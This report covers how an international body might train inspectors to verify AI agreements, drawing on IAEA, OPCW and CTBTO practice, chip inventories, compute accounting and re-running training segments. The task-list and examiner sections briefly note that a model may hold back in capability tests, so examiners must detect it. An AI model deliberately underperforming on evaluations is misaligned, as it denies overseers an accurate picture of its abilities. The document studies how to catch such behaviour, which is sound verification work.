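# Training specialists to verify international AI agreements

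## What verification specialists do and why they need special training

Verification means comparing a party's statements with independent evidence to check whether it is keeping an agreement. In arms control, some verification specialists travel to nuclear plants, chemical factories and suspected test sites, while others stay at headquarters and study measurements, accounts and satellite images. An inspectorate is the body that employs inspectors and judges what they find. In recent years, researchers have worked out how states might check an agreement that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Their schemes need people as well as devices, but no school trains those people yet.

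### Three organisations that already inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses measures called safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The agency sends its own employees to inspect the same plants year after year, and many of them are trained in physics, chemistry or engineering.

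The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Its inspectors watched states destroy their declared stockpiles until July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its own. They still visit commercial chemical plants whose products could be used as weapons or to make them, and they investigate reports of chemical attacks. OPCW teams include analytical chemists, chemical engineers and munitions experts.

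The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) prepares to enforce a ban on all nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. A preparatory commission already runs more than 300 stations that record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactivity. Once the treaty is in force, a team of up to forty people could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an explosion. The commission trains experts whom states nominate and tests them in exercises, rather than keeping a standing corps of inspectors. This is the nearest precedent for AI because it prepares a workforce for a treaty that does not yet bind anyone.

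### From declaration to finding at a nuclear plant

For example, a state with a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium begins with a declaration, a formal statement of what it holds or does. The state describes the plant's design to the IAEA and then reports every receipt and shipment and the stock on hand. About once a year, the operator stops production and counts and weighs all the uranium on site.

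Inspectors arrive with the declared list. They read identification numbers on drums and fuel assemblies, choose a random sample, weigh it and measure its radiation without opening the containers, a technique known as nondestructive assay. They also take small samples for the agency's laboratory. Where earlier teams left seals and cameras, the inspectors look for signs of tampering and review the recordings. Then comes a sum that every safeguards inspector knows:

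material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant began the year with 50 tonnes, received 400 and shipped 390. According to its books, it should now have 60 tonnes. If the measured stock is 59.9 tonnes, 100 kilograms are unaccounted for. Weighing and sampling always involve some error, so the agency's statisticians check whether the gap is within the normal error for such a plant. A gap outside that range may still have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty scale or uranium stuck in the pipework, and inspectors go back to the operator with questions.

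The inspector on site collects facts. Colleagues at headquarters combine them with other information and draw the conclusion, which the agency reports to the state. If a serious discrepancy stays unexplained, the Director General takes it to the agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 states, which can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. A careless note made on the factory floor may therefore reach diplomats who have strong reasons to attack it.

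### AI chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run large AI models. Companies install thousands of these chips in buildings called data centres, with power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The same kind of chip can then run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference.

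The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, in effect a single addition or multiplication. Legislators have already used it. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, obliged companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. An inspector can estimate the size of a run from four numbers:

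FLOP = number of chips × top speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

### The same steps at an imagined data centre

Imagine a treaty that forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without prior approval. A state declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. One day of training then amounts to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the whole building would need roughly 145 days to reach the limit. (These figures, like those for the fuel plant, are illustrative.)

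The inspectors come 180 days after the last visit. The declaration lists 2,500 servers with eight chips each, but the inspectors count 2,492, so 64 chips are missing. The operator shows papers for eight servers sent away for repair, and the team notes the serial numbers and asks the repair firm to confirm them. This half of the job closely resembles a nuclear inspection. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), states could begin such visits at once if they granted access. Inspectors would count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure that none left the building.

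The other half has no close nuclear counterpart. Uranium can be identified by its radiation, but examining a chip does not reveal what it computed last month. Inspectors have to reconstruct how the chips were used, and Scher and Thiergart describe a method for this called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, the inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, 20,000 chips provide 86.4 million chip-hours over 180 days. If the register correctly assigns 70 million of them to answering customers' requests, 16.4 million remain. A forbidden run would take about 69 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of top speed and 46 million even at 60 per cent, so it could not have taken place in this building alone.

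The site could have housed a quarter of a large run. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out such a run, so headquarters would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours from every declared site. The weakest step is the assumption in "if that is true". Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work and compare results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trust with the secrets involved, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. They also doubt that power consumption alone would reveal what the chips were doing if a state were trying to hide it. For now, a finding about chip use would therefore rest on weaker evidence than a finding about uranium.

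### Which rules inspectors might have to check

Scher and Thiergart examine how to verify the location of chips, the size of training runs and the results of model evaluations. Instead of counting chips by hand, verifiers could have each chip respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its responses would show roughly where it is. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret cryptographic key, because another machine can then respond in its place.

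For training runs, besides the accounting described above, states could agree to throttle the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips keep fast links among themselves but have only a very narrow link to the outside, which can carry text for users but not the huge volume of numerical corrections that chips exchange during a training run. Inspectors would then have to check cabling and network equipment, and return to confirm that nobody had changed them.

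Model evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it helps a layperson to build a weapon. The inspector has to establish that the tested model is the one the developer really uses, and the test must not let either side steal the other's secrets. Some chips have protected areas that can run only code both sides have approved, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They add that the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

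*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not passed formal peer review, covers a wider range of rules, including those on safety tests before release, transparency, the sharing of benefits and military limits. It argues that much of the verification problem is the same for all of these rules, because inspectors must always find out which models, data and code a party used. It divides the work into confirming that declared uses of large numbers of chips comply with the rules and confirming that no undeclared uses exist.

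Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks for both tasks. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two rely on devices attached from outside, one tapping the network between chips and the other measuring quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff who lie.

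The less inspectors can prove with the devices, the more an early agreement would depend on people who count, ask questions and read records. Scher and Thiergart also observe that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Both works draw on existing literature and expert opinion, and neither involved testing an inspection team. They also leave open which rules would be worth checking. Scher and Thiergart focused on the size of AI training runs partly because it sometimes indicates risk, but they expect that states may later have to regulate inference, or the further training that a model receives after its main run, so a course for specialists built around one FLOP limit could be out of date before its first graduates started work.

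### Why existing professionals would need retraining

An AI engineer in the imagined data centre would see things that others miss. She might notice that servers declared as serving customers have the dense cabling of a training cluster. But she might then open a cabinet that the agreement gives her no right to open, or copy a log file to her own laptop, which would let the host state claim that she altered it. She has no training in inspection law (the rights and duties that an agreement gives to inspectors and hosts) or in evidence handling, which requires an unbroken record of who held each file or sample. Her neutrality could also be questioned if she used to work for, or owns shares in, a competitor of the company she inspects.

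Experienced nuclear inspectors would avoid these mistakes. They would stay within their mandate, seal the right door and write a report that stands up to hostile scrutiny. But they could accept a register of computing jobs that is missing entries for half the night, or take a correct chip count as evidence that the chips were not used for anything forbidden. They would not know which follow-up questions to ask if the operator was hiding something.

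An AI inspectorate could pair an engineer with a colleague who deals with the host. The OPCW's mixed teams show that the idea is sound, and an AI inspectorate would probably copy it. Pairing reduces what each person must learn, but each still needs some of the other's knowledge. The engineer must record her observations in a form that headquarters can defend as evidence, and her colleague must understand them well enough to press the point with the host. Hosts also tend to want few outsiders near their trade secrets, which is a reason not to send two people for every question. Nobody has yet tested how much of the other's profession each would need to know for AI inspections.

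### The political position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no published international agreement limits the size of training runs or requires states to declare their AI chips, and there is no international inspectorate for AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is drafted as a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not provide for international inspectors.

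The United States and China, which lead in AI, ended a September summit in Washington between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews quotes both official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence", because Trump prefers that term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

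The incident channel could create a few specialist posts. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably on dedicated technical staff. These staff would receive and interpret messages, but nothing in the announced arrangement would let them enter the other country's data centres.

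Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the same gathering, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The presidents' fourth meeting this year was days away when The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation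 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) on 3 December.

In the United States, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

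The accord's main value to a future inspectorate is its use of external evaluators. If the companies keep their word, more outsiders will learn how to examine an AI developer from within. But they will work by arrangement with the company and have no duty to satisfy a rival state. None of the four commitments covers where chips are or how large a training run may be.

Anyone who wants inspectors ready for a later agreement therefore has to prepare them before a treaty defines the job. The work divides into these stages:

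1. List the tasks an inspector must be able to perform.
2. Find candidates.
3. Teach them the basics and supervise their first inspections.
4. Let them practise measurements on real equipment.
5. Test them at mock facilities.
6. Settle their access to secrets and their acceptance by states.
7. Start early enough for all of this to be finished in time.

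## Listing the tasks an AI inspector must be able to perform

The IAEA plans its courses from a list of what inspectors do on the job. Using a method called the Systematic Approach to Training, it ties each lesson to a competence the job requires and then tests whether trainees have attained it. Jaime Vidaurre-Henry, then head of the agency's safeguards training section, and two colleagues explained why it chose this method in the IAEA Bulletin (2001). An AI inspectorate could use the same method, but nobody yet does the job whose tasks it would need to list.

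### From a job to a course

One small duty of a nuclear inspector is to seal a container. A course for this duty might take shape as follows:

1. Analyse the job. Instructors watch experienced inspectors and write down each action, such as checking the container's number and noting the number of the seal.
2. Set the competences. The instructors state what a trainee must know and do, and how well: for example, attach ten seals and record every number correctly.
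3. Design the training. They write the test first, then the lessons and exercises that lead up to it.
4. Teach the course.
5. Evaluate it. Trainees take the test, and the agency later checks how their seals held up in the field.
6. Revise it. If field teams report badly attached seals, or the agency buys a new type, the instructors go back to the job analysis.

Nuclear power plants used the approach before the inspectorate did. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. A presidential commission found their training greatly deficient, and American plants later rebuilt their courses around the tasks that operators perform. In 2001 the IAEA Bulletin article described the approach as international best practice for plant operators.

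The IAEA adopted the systematic approach because it had given its inspectors harder tasks during the 1990s, and its conclusions depended more and more on their competence. A conventional course ends when the lecturers have covered the syllabus, which doesn't prove that anyone can do the work. The systematic approach lets the agency demonstrate that its inspectors have every competence on the list. Vidaurre-Henry and colleagues also expected it to make courses more consistent and efficient, though they gave no test results from before and after the change.

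The first difficulty in training AI inspectors is the job analysis, because there are no experienced inspectors to observe. Instructors would have to derive the tasks from published verification proposals, and the competences they identified would be guesses until someone tested them in a data centre.

### Four roles drawn from the verification literature

Baker and colleagues divide the verification problem into four questions, two about declared uses of chips and two about undeclared uses. For declared uses, they ask whether the declared models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and whether the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require. For undeclared uses, they ask whether the declared uses account for everything the known data centres did, and whether anyone has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that they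 could use to break the rules.

Four roles could cover these questions. A hardware inspector checks the chips and the building. A training-run analyst works out what the chips did and how a developer produced its models. A model-evaluation examiner tests whether a model has the required properties, and an information analyst looks for anything undeclared. No inspectorate has adopted this division, and a small one might give two roles to the same person.

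Published proposals agree most on the hardware inspector. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and six include satellite images, but only three would re-run declared workloads. These counts are a rough guide to priorities, since the proposals overlap heavily and Aaron Scher is an author of two of them. One of those two, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for continuous on-site verification of chip use. It cites as a precedent American slaughterhouses, which are not allowed to operate without a government inspector on site.

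The training-run analyst needs more mathematics. Training repeatedly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a run into short segments. The developer saves the model at the start and end of each segment, records which data it used, and publishes a digital fingerprint of these records that makes later changes detectable. A random draw selects the segments to check only after the fingerprint is published. The analyst restores the saved starting point, repeats the training steps, and measures the difference between her result and the recorded one, relative to how much the weights changed during the segment.

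An analyst who re-runs training will rarely match the recorded result to the last digit, so she has to know how much deviation is normal. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult in training systems built for speed. She must also confirm that the finished model belongs to the record she checked, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure that rejects the record if it contains no matching fingerprint. *SciCheck* was written with scientists in mind, who have less to gain from deception than a state breaking a treaty. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool a re-run as an unsolved problem.

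An information analyst can do much of the work without the consent of the state concerned. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* groups ten methods by the access they need. One category, which diplomats call national technical means, needs little or none. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, used company records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

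Satellite images help with large sites too. A data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips it can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten report these results but note that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

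The examiner's competence is the hardest to define. Inspectors can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), verifying what an AI model can do requires an inspector as capable as the people she inspects. She has to get the model to show its full ability in a test, even though its developer, or the model itself, may have reasons to hold back.

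### The task list

The table lists ten tasks for the four roles. No inspectorate has set pass standards for these tasks, so the standards in the table are illustrative. The estimates in years are Scher and Thiergart's, from November 2024. Some of the research has moved slowly since then. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still listed proof of training among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes, though it rated physical inspection as already deployable.

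| Role | Task | Evidence examined | Knowledge needed | Pass standard | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware inspector | Reconcile the declared chip inventory with the racks | Inventory, serial numbers, repair and transfer papers | Server and chip models, random sampling | Finds every altered server in the sample and clears every innocent difference | Exists: usable in under a year |
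| Hardware inspector | Check limits on the links between groups of chips | Cabling, switch settings, camera recordings | Data-centre networks | Finds one added cable and one changed setting | Exists: usable in under a year, but new ways of training may defeat it |
| Hardware inspector | Confirm that a data centre is switched off | Power meters, backup generators, thermal images | Electricity supply and cooling | Finds a concealed power source | Exists: usable in under a year |
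| Training-run analyst | Account for the declared chip-hours | Register of chip use, chip count | Job scheduling, arithmetic of training runs | Comes within 5 per cent of the instructors' figure for unexplained hours | Partly exists: under a year, medium feasibility |
| Training-run analyst | Re-run a sample of a declared training run | Saved models, training data, code | Machine-learning engineering, statistics | Rejects forged segments and accepts honest ones | Research: one to five years |
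| Information analyst | Trace chips to their owners | Sales, customs and company records | Chip supply chain, trade data | Names the right owner for 80 per cent of a test file and marks the rest as unknown | Exists: researchers use it now |
| Information analyst | Look for undeclared data centres | Satellite images, building permits, electricity records | Cooling and power equipment | Finds every site above 10 megawatts in a test set | Exists for large sites, unreliable for small ones |
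| Information analyst | Interview staff and compare their accounts | Interview notes, staff lists, declarations | Questioning, routines of AI developers | Finds a planted contradiction without suggesting answers | Exists: usable in under a year, effectiveness unknown |
| Model-evaluation examiner | Confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Digital fingerprints of the model and its code | Cryptography, secure hardware | Detects a substituted model | Research: one to four years |
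| Model-evaluation examiner | Repeat a declared safety test | Test questions, answers, settings | Experimental design, the subject of the test | Reproduces the result and recognises a model that holds back | Repetition exists; recognising a model that holds back is research |

### One row in full: the chip inventory

The row on the chip inventory covers several tasks. In the earlier example, a data centre declares 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers. Before the visit, the inspector compares the declaration with the manufacturer's shipping records and marks any chip that also appears on another site's list. On arrival, she counts the servers. An operator could remove the chips and leave the casings in the racks, so she also opens a random sample of servers. She draws the sample on site so that the operator has no time to prepare those servers.

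How many servers she opens depends on how many missing chips would matter, and that depends on the treaty. Among the four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that set a limit on training runs, the strictest, the draft treaty, bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two others draw the line at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. On the assumptions used earlier (10¹⁵ operations per second, 40 per cent of top speed, 180 days between visits), about 160 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before the inspectors returned. That is 20 servers. The chance of overlooking them is roughly:

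chance of missing every altered server = (1 − share of servers altered)^(number of servers opened)

If 20 of 2,500 servers have been altered, an inspector has to open about 370 to reduce the chance of missing them all to 5 per cent. At five minutes per server, this would take a team of four a full working day. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the whole building would need about four years to reach it, so a much smaller sample would be enough, provided headquarters watched for chips pooled from several sites. The draft treaty sets a much lower threshold and would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100 chips. To detect the loss of two eight-chip servers, it would make sense to open all 2,500.

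Inside each server, the inspector reads the serial numbers and compares them with the list. A label can be moved to a worthless chip, so she also needs proof that the chip itself is genuine. Nvidia already offers such a check for US export controls. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and lets Nvidia verify their identity and location during inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also plans physical checks. A rival state would be unlikely to accept an American manufacturer's word, so its inspectors would have to understand the tool well enough to test it themselves.

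The inspector must then account for differences between the operator's list and the hardware on site. Some servers may be away for repair, and a technician may have swapped two others without updating the list. The treaty must also specify whether a broken chip or a spare still in its box counts. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification, calls such definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". The inspector reports any difference that the operator's documents do not explain, without guessing at the motive.

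A fair test of this skill must include both planted violations and innocent differences. Suppose instructors set up 40 servers, empty three of them, and send two more away with genuine repair papers. A trainee passes if she finds the three and clears the two. She fails if she reports all five as violations, even though she found every real one. False accusations like these would do the inspectorate great harm, because hosts would stop taking its findings seriously.

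The training-run analyst also uses the sampling formula. If a developer has forged a tenth of the segments in a training record, re-running 29 randomly chosen segments gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one forgery. If only one segment in a hundred is forged, she needs to re-run 299 for the same chance. Neither sample would reveal a run that the developer left out of the records, so accounting for chip-hours is a separate task.

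### Krawec's mapping of nuclear tools

A task list can also start from what nuclear inspectors and analysts already do. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The IAEA groups these tools by whether the information comes from the state, from inspectors, or from other sources such as news reports. For each tool, Krawec looked for one counterpart in the control of AI chips and another in the development of models. Krawec then assessed how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to build it, and whether it could be ready within a year.

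The paper considers how feasible AI versions of three IAEA tools would be. The agency's Open Source Information System gathers news, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear activities twice a day and labels them automatically. Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it from public information without anyone's permission. Through the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states share trade data and other information beyond what they are obliged to provide. Krawec rates the feasibility of an AI version as medium. AI developers already publish reports on their models and might add the results of outside audits, but only if they wish to. The physical inventory listing, a complete list of the nuclear material at a plant, would become a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because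 no existing authority could demand it.

This last rating differs from that of Scher and Thiergart, who consider a register of chips highly feasible within a year. They assume that governments want the register, while Krawec asks whether anyone could order it today. Course planners should follow Scher and Thiergart here, because an instructor needs no authority to write a fictitious inventory for a borrowed server room.

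The database case is the most useful of the three for training, because the job already exists and instructors could watch it being done. Each IAEA analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items and correcting their labels. An AI information analyst could learn much of this routine at the IAEA in Vienna.

Krawec does not say who would operate the tools, what those people would have to know, how anyone would judge their work, or how the four criteria combine into a single rating. A more basic limit is that a search that begins with nuclear tools will find AI tasks that resemble them and miss tasks such as re-running a training segment, which resembles nothing a nuclear inspector does. Krawec's mapping therefore works best as a check on whether a list derived from AI proposals has left out something the IAEA learned to do long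 ago.

### How Iraq changed the inspectors' task list

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked the material that states had declared. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Part of it was at the Tuwaitha research centre, where the IAEA had regularly inspected the declared reactors. The inspectors on those earlier visits had done what their task list required, but the list included no task for finding what Iraq had not declared.

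The agency responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, named for its goal of delivering proposals within two years. The training section began work on what it called an enhanced curriculum, described in the IAEA Bulletin. New inspectors still started with an introductory course on declared material, and the section added new courses to it. A week-long seminar explained the changed system, and a course on environmental sampling taught inspectors to wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material that a state might have failed to report.

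Another course covered proliferation indicators, the visible signs of secret nuclear work, such as equipment that does not fit the declared purpose of a building. The training section then found that inspectors also needed to learn how to notice these signs. A course on observational skills taught them to look for, recognise and remember details of buildings and equipment and to draw conclusions from them. A four-day workshop taught headquarters staff to combine inspection results with other information in a report on the whole state. Preparing these reports involved searching databases and protecting confidential material, so the section added courses on both.

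Much of this has a counterpart for AI. An indicator course could teach hardware inspectors to recognise a cooling plant far too large for the declared number of chips, or cables that lead to a room missing from the plans. The workshop on state evaluation would suit information analysts. Environmental sampling has no obvious equivalent, since chips keep no such traces. The IAEA added the search for undeclared activity to its inspectors' tasks only after a failure, but an AI inspectorate could include it from the beginning.

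### How often the list would need revision

The IAEA's revision took years. A decade after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA Bulletin still described courses on satellite images and the new rights of access as recent additions. Revisions for AI may have to come faster. In the Uppsala University blog post *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari claim that AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months and that inspection protocols would need continuous revision. By contrast, they write, the Chemical Weapons Convention's protocols from 1997 largely hold today. If their figure is right, a decade would span 5 to 20 such AI cycles.

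The figure deserves some caution. The post came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, but it cites no measurement for the length of the AI cycle. It also refers to what AI systems can do, which is only one of the things that determine an inspector's work. For example, counting servers in 2028 will be much like counting them now, even if the models running on them have changed greatly.

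Scher and Thiergart offer a better guide, since they ask which methods would still work if developers changed how they build AI. They expect that re-running workloads and having inspectors read a developer's code would both remain relevant, though the details would change. Limits on the links between chips would be more fragile, because they depend on how developers train large language models today. An inspector's ability to trace cables will therefore stay useful longer than their knowledge of which cables matter.

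The method for a task can change while the task stays the same, as it has for re-running. *OVIG* (June 2026), *Training Witnesses* (September) and *SciCheck* (November) each use a different procedure. An analyst trained on one would need to learn new software for the others, but to pass she would still have to reject forged segments and accept genuine ones.

New proposals can also add tasks. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested pausing the training of frontier models for perhaps ten years, as two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips capable of training such models and produce inference-only chips, which can run existing ones. An inspector would then have to establish that a chip is of little use for training, which requires more expertise in chip design than any of the ten tasks in the table.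 This check would matter because chips made for inference can sometimes be adapted for training, as someone had already done with an Amazon chip that Scher and Thiergart mention.

A lower limit on training runs would have a similar effect without any new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits will have to fall as developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with less computation. Information analysts would then have to look for hidden sites below 10 megawatts. Satellite images are unreliable at that size, so the analysts would depend more on sales records and informants.

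Under a sensible schedule, the inspectorate would review the methods for training runs and model tests every six months and the rest of the list once a year, with an extra review whenever the treaty changes or an inspection misses something. Serving inspectors would need short refresher courses to match these reviews. The IAEA calls new inspectors back for further courses within a year or two, but at the fast end of the Uppsala estimate, AI would have gone through two to four cycles by then.

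### Training for methods that do not exist yet

Sceptics may object that it is too early to teach half of this, because engineers have yet to build the methods. Research partly supports them. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as cryptographic proof of training and counters that record the operations inside each chip, are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the counters and another four years until enough chips have them. Somebody who learned to read such counters today could wait five and a half to eight years to use the skill.

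The usual reply is that people can stand in for missing devices. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code that runs on the chips, or sit beside a developer's staff during a model evaluation. A blogger writing as David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, takes a similar view in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. He expects a treaty to pause training, if signed today, would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to restart.

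An inspector's presence can sometimes make an immature device useful. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and a state could accept slightly slower training in order to hide it. Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector read the operator's code and measure the power draw while the chips do approved work. The inspectorate would then watch only the meters and send an inspector back if the readings changed. They thought this could be ready within two years. Trainees could practise both the inspection and the monitoring now, on any cluster whose owner agrees.

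Human inspection has limits as a substitute for verification devices. Code and model weights may be among a government's best-guarded secrets, and Scher and Thiergart compare their sensitivity in some scenarios to that of the location of nuclear weapons. If a host refuses to let inspectors read code, neither the device nor its substitute is available. Inspections also take many people and cannot cover every hour of the day. Physical inspection is only partly ready, too. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose top level combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for active deception, and which its creators consider not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

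The objection fails for the hardware inspector, because the core tasks need no new invention. It is stronger for the training-run analyst, although she can already learn the statistics and practise re-running training on small models. It is strongest for the model-evaluation examiner. She can attend a test to make sure that it takes place as agreed, but this does not establish whether the test measures the danger. Scher and Thiergart think there may never be a working way to prove the full capabilities of sufficiently advanced systems. An inspectorate with a small budget could fill the hardware and information posts first and hire a few experienced evaluators as examiners, who would help develop the methods before teaching them to others.

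## Where candidates come from

The IAEA can ask prospective inspectors for years of experience because nuclear plants, laboratories and regulators have already taught them how reactors and fuel factories work. When governments feared that too few of them would apply, or that applicants would come from too few countries, they set up traineeships, fellowships and summer schools. AI companies employ many people who understand chips and training runs, but hardly any programmes help them move into verification.

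### Whom the IAEA hires

In 2001 a new IAEA inspector needed a university degree, experience of national or international safeguards, and at least six years' relevant experience in the nuclear field, preferably in running nuclear plants. A higher grade required ten years. The IAEA Bulletin listed degrees in nuclear science, chemistry, physics, engineering and electronics as suitable, and accounting as possibly relevant. The agency taught recruits its inspection methods after hiring them.

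At the end of 2000 the IAEA had 213 designated inspectors. About a quarter came from nuclear physics and related sciences, a fifth from nuclear engineering, 29 per cent from other branches of engineering and 14 per cent from chemistry. Only 7 per cent came from accounting, economics, business administration and similar fields, although auditing a plant's books is one of an inspector's main duties. The IAEA seems to have found it easier to teach accounting to physicists than to recruit accountants and teach them physics.

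The agency has since opened the job to a wider group. Under the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice for the lower grade, applicants may hold degrees in information analysis or international relations if they specialised in a field relevant to nuclear engineering or technology. Five years' experience is enough, preferably but not necessarily in the nuclear field. Earlier verification work is now desirable rather than compulsory. Applicants must still know the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium mine to waste store) and show that they can analyse data and write accurate reports in English. Successful applicants begin with six months of training.

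For analysts at headquarters, the IAEA's *Senior Safeguards Analyst (State Declarations)(P5)* lists computer science and accounting among the accepted degrees and requires five years' work with information, including complex databases. An AI information analyst could probably meet most of these requirements today. Senior inspectors still need a degree with a nuclear emphasis, according to the IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)*.

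An AI inspectorate that copied the 2001 rules would ask for six years' experience in large AI data centres. Few people have that much experience, because clusters large enough for a treaty to cover were rare in 2020. The 2025 rules are a better model: several years in related work, basic knowledge of the technology, and proof that the applicant can turn observations into a sound report.

### Programmes for countries with little nuclear industry

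The IAEA's inspectors came from 69 countries in 2001. North America and the European Union each supplied 22 per cent of them, Africa 10 per cent and South America 6 per cent. According to the IAEA Bulletin, a credible inspectorate needs a broad range of nationalities, but industrialised countries have more advanced nuclear industries and so can offer more experienced professionals. In the divisions that carry out inspections, 38 per cent of inspectors came from developing countries.

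The agency had been working on this imbalance since 1983 through a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals. The IAEA's *Safeguards training* describes a ten-month programme aimed especially at people from states with little or no nuclear industry, who could afterwards work for the IAEA or their own country's safeguards authority. The 2025 traineeship was scheduled to last about nine months, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Traineeship Programme for Young Graduates and Junior Professionals* (2024), and the next will last about eight.

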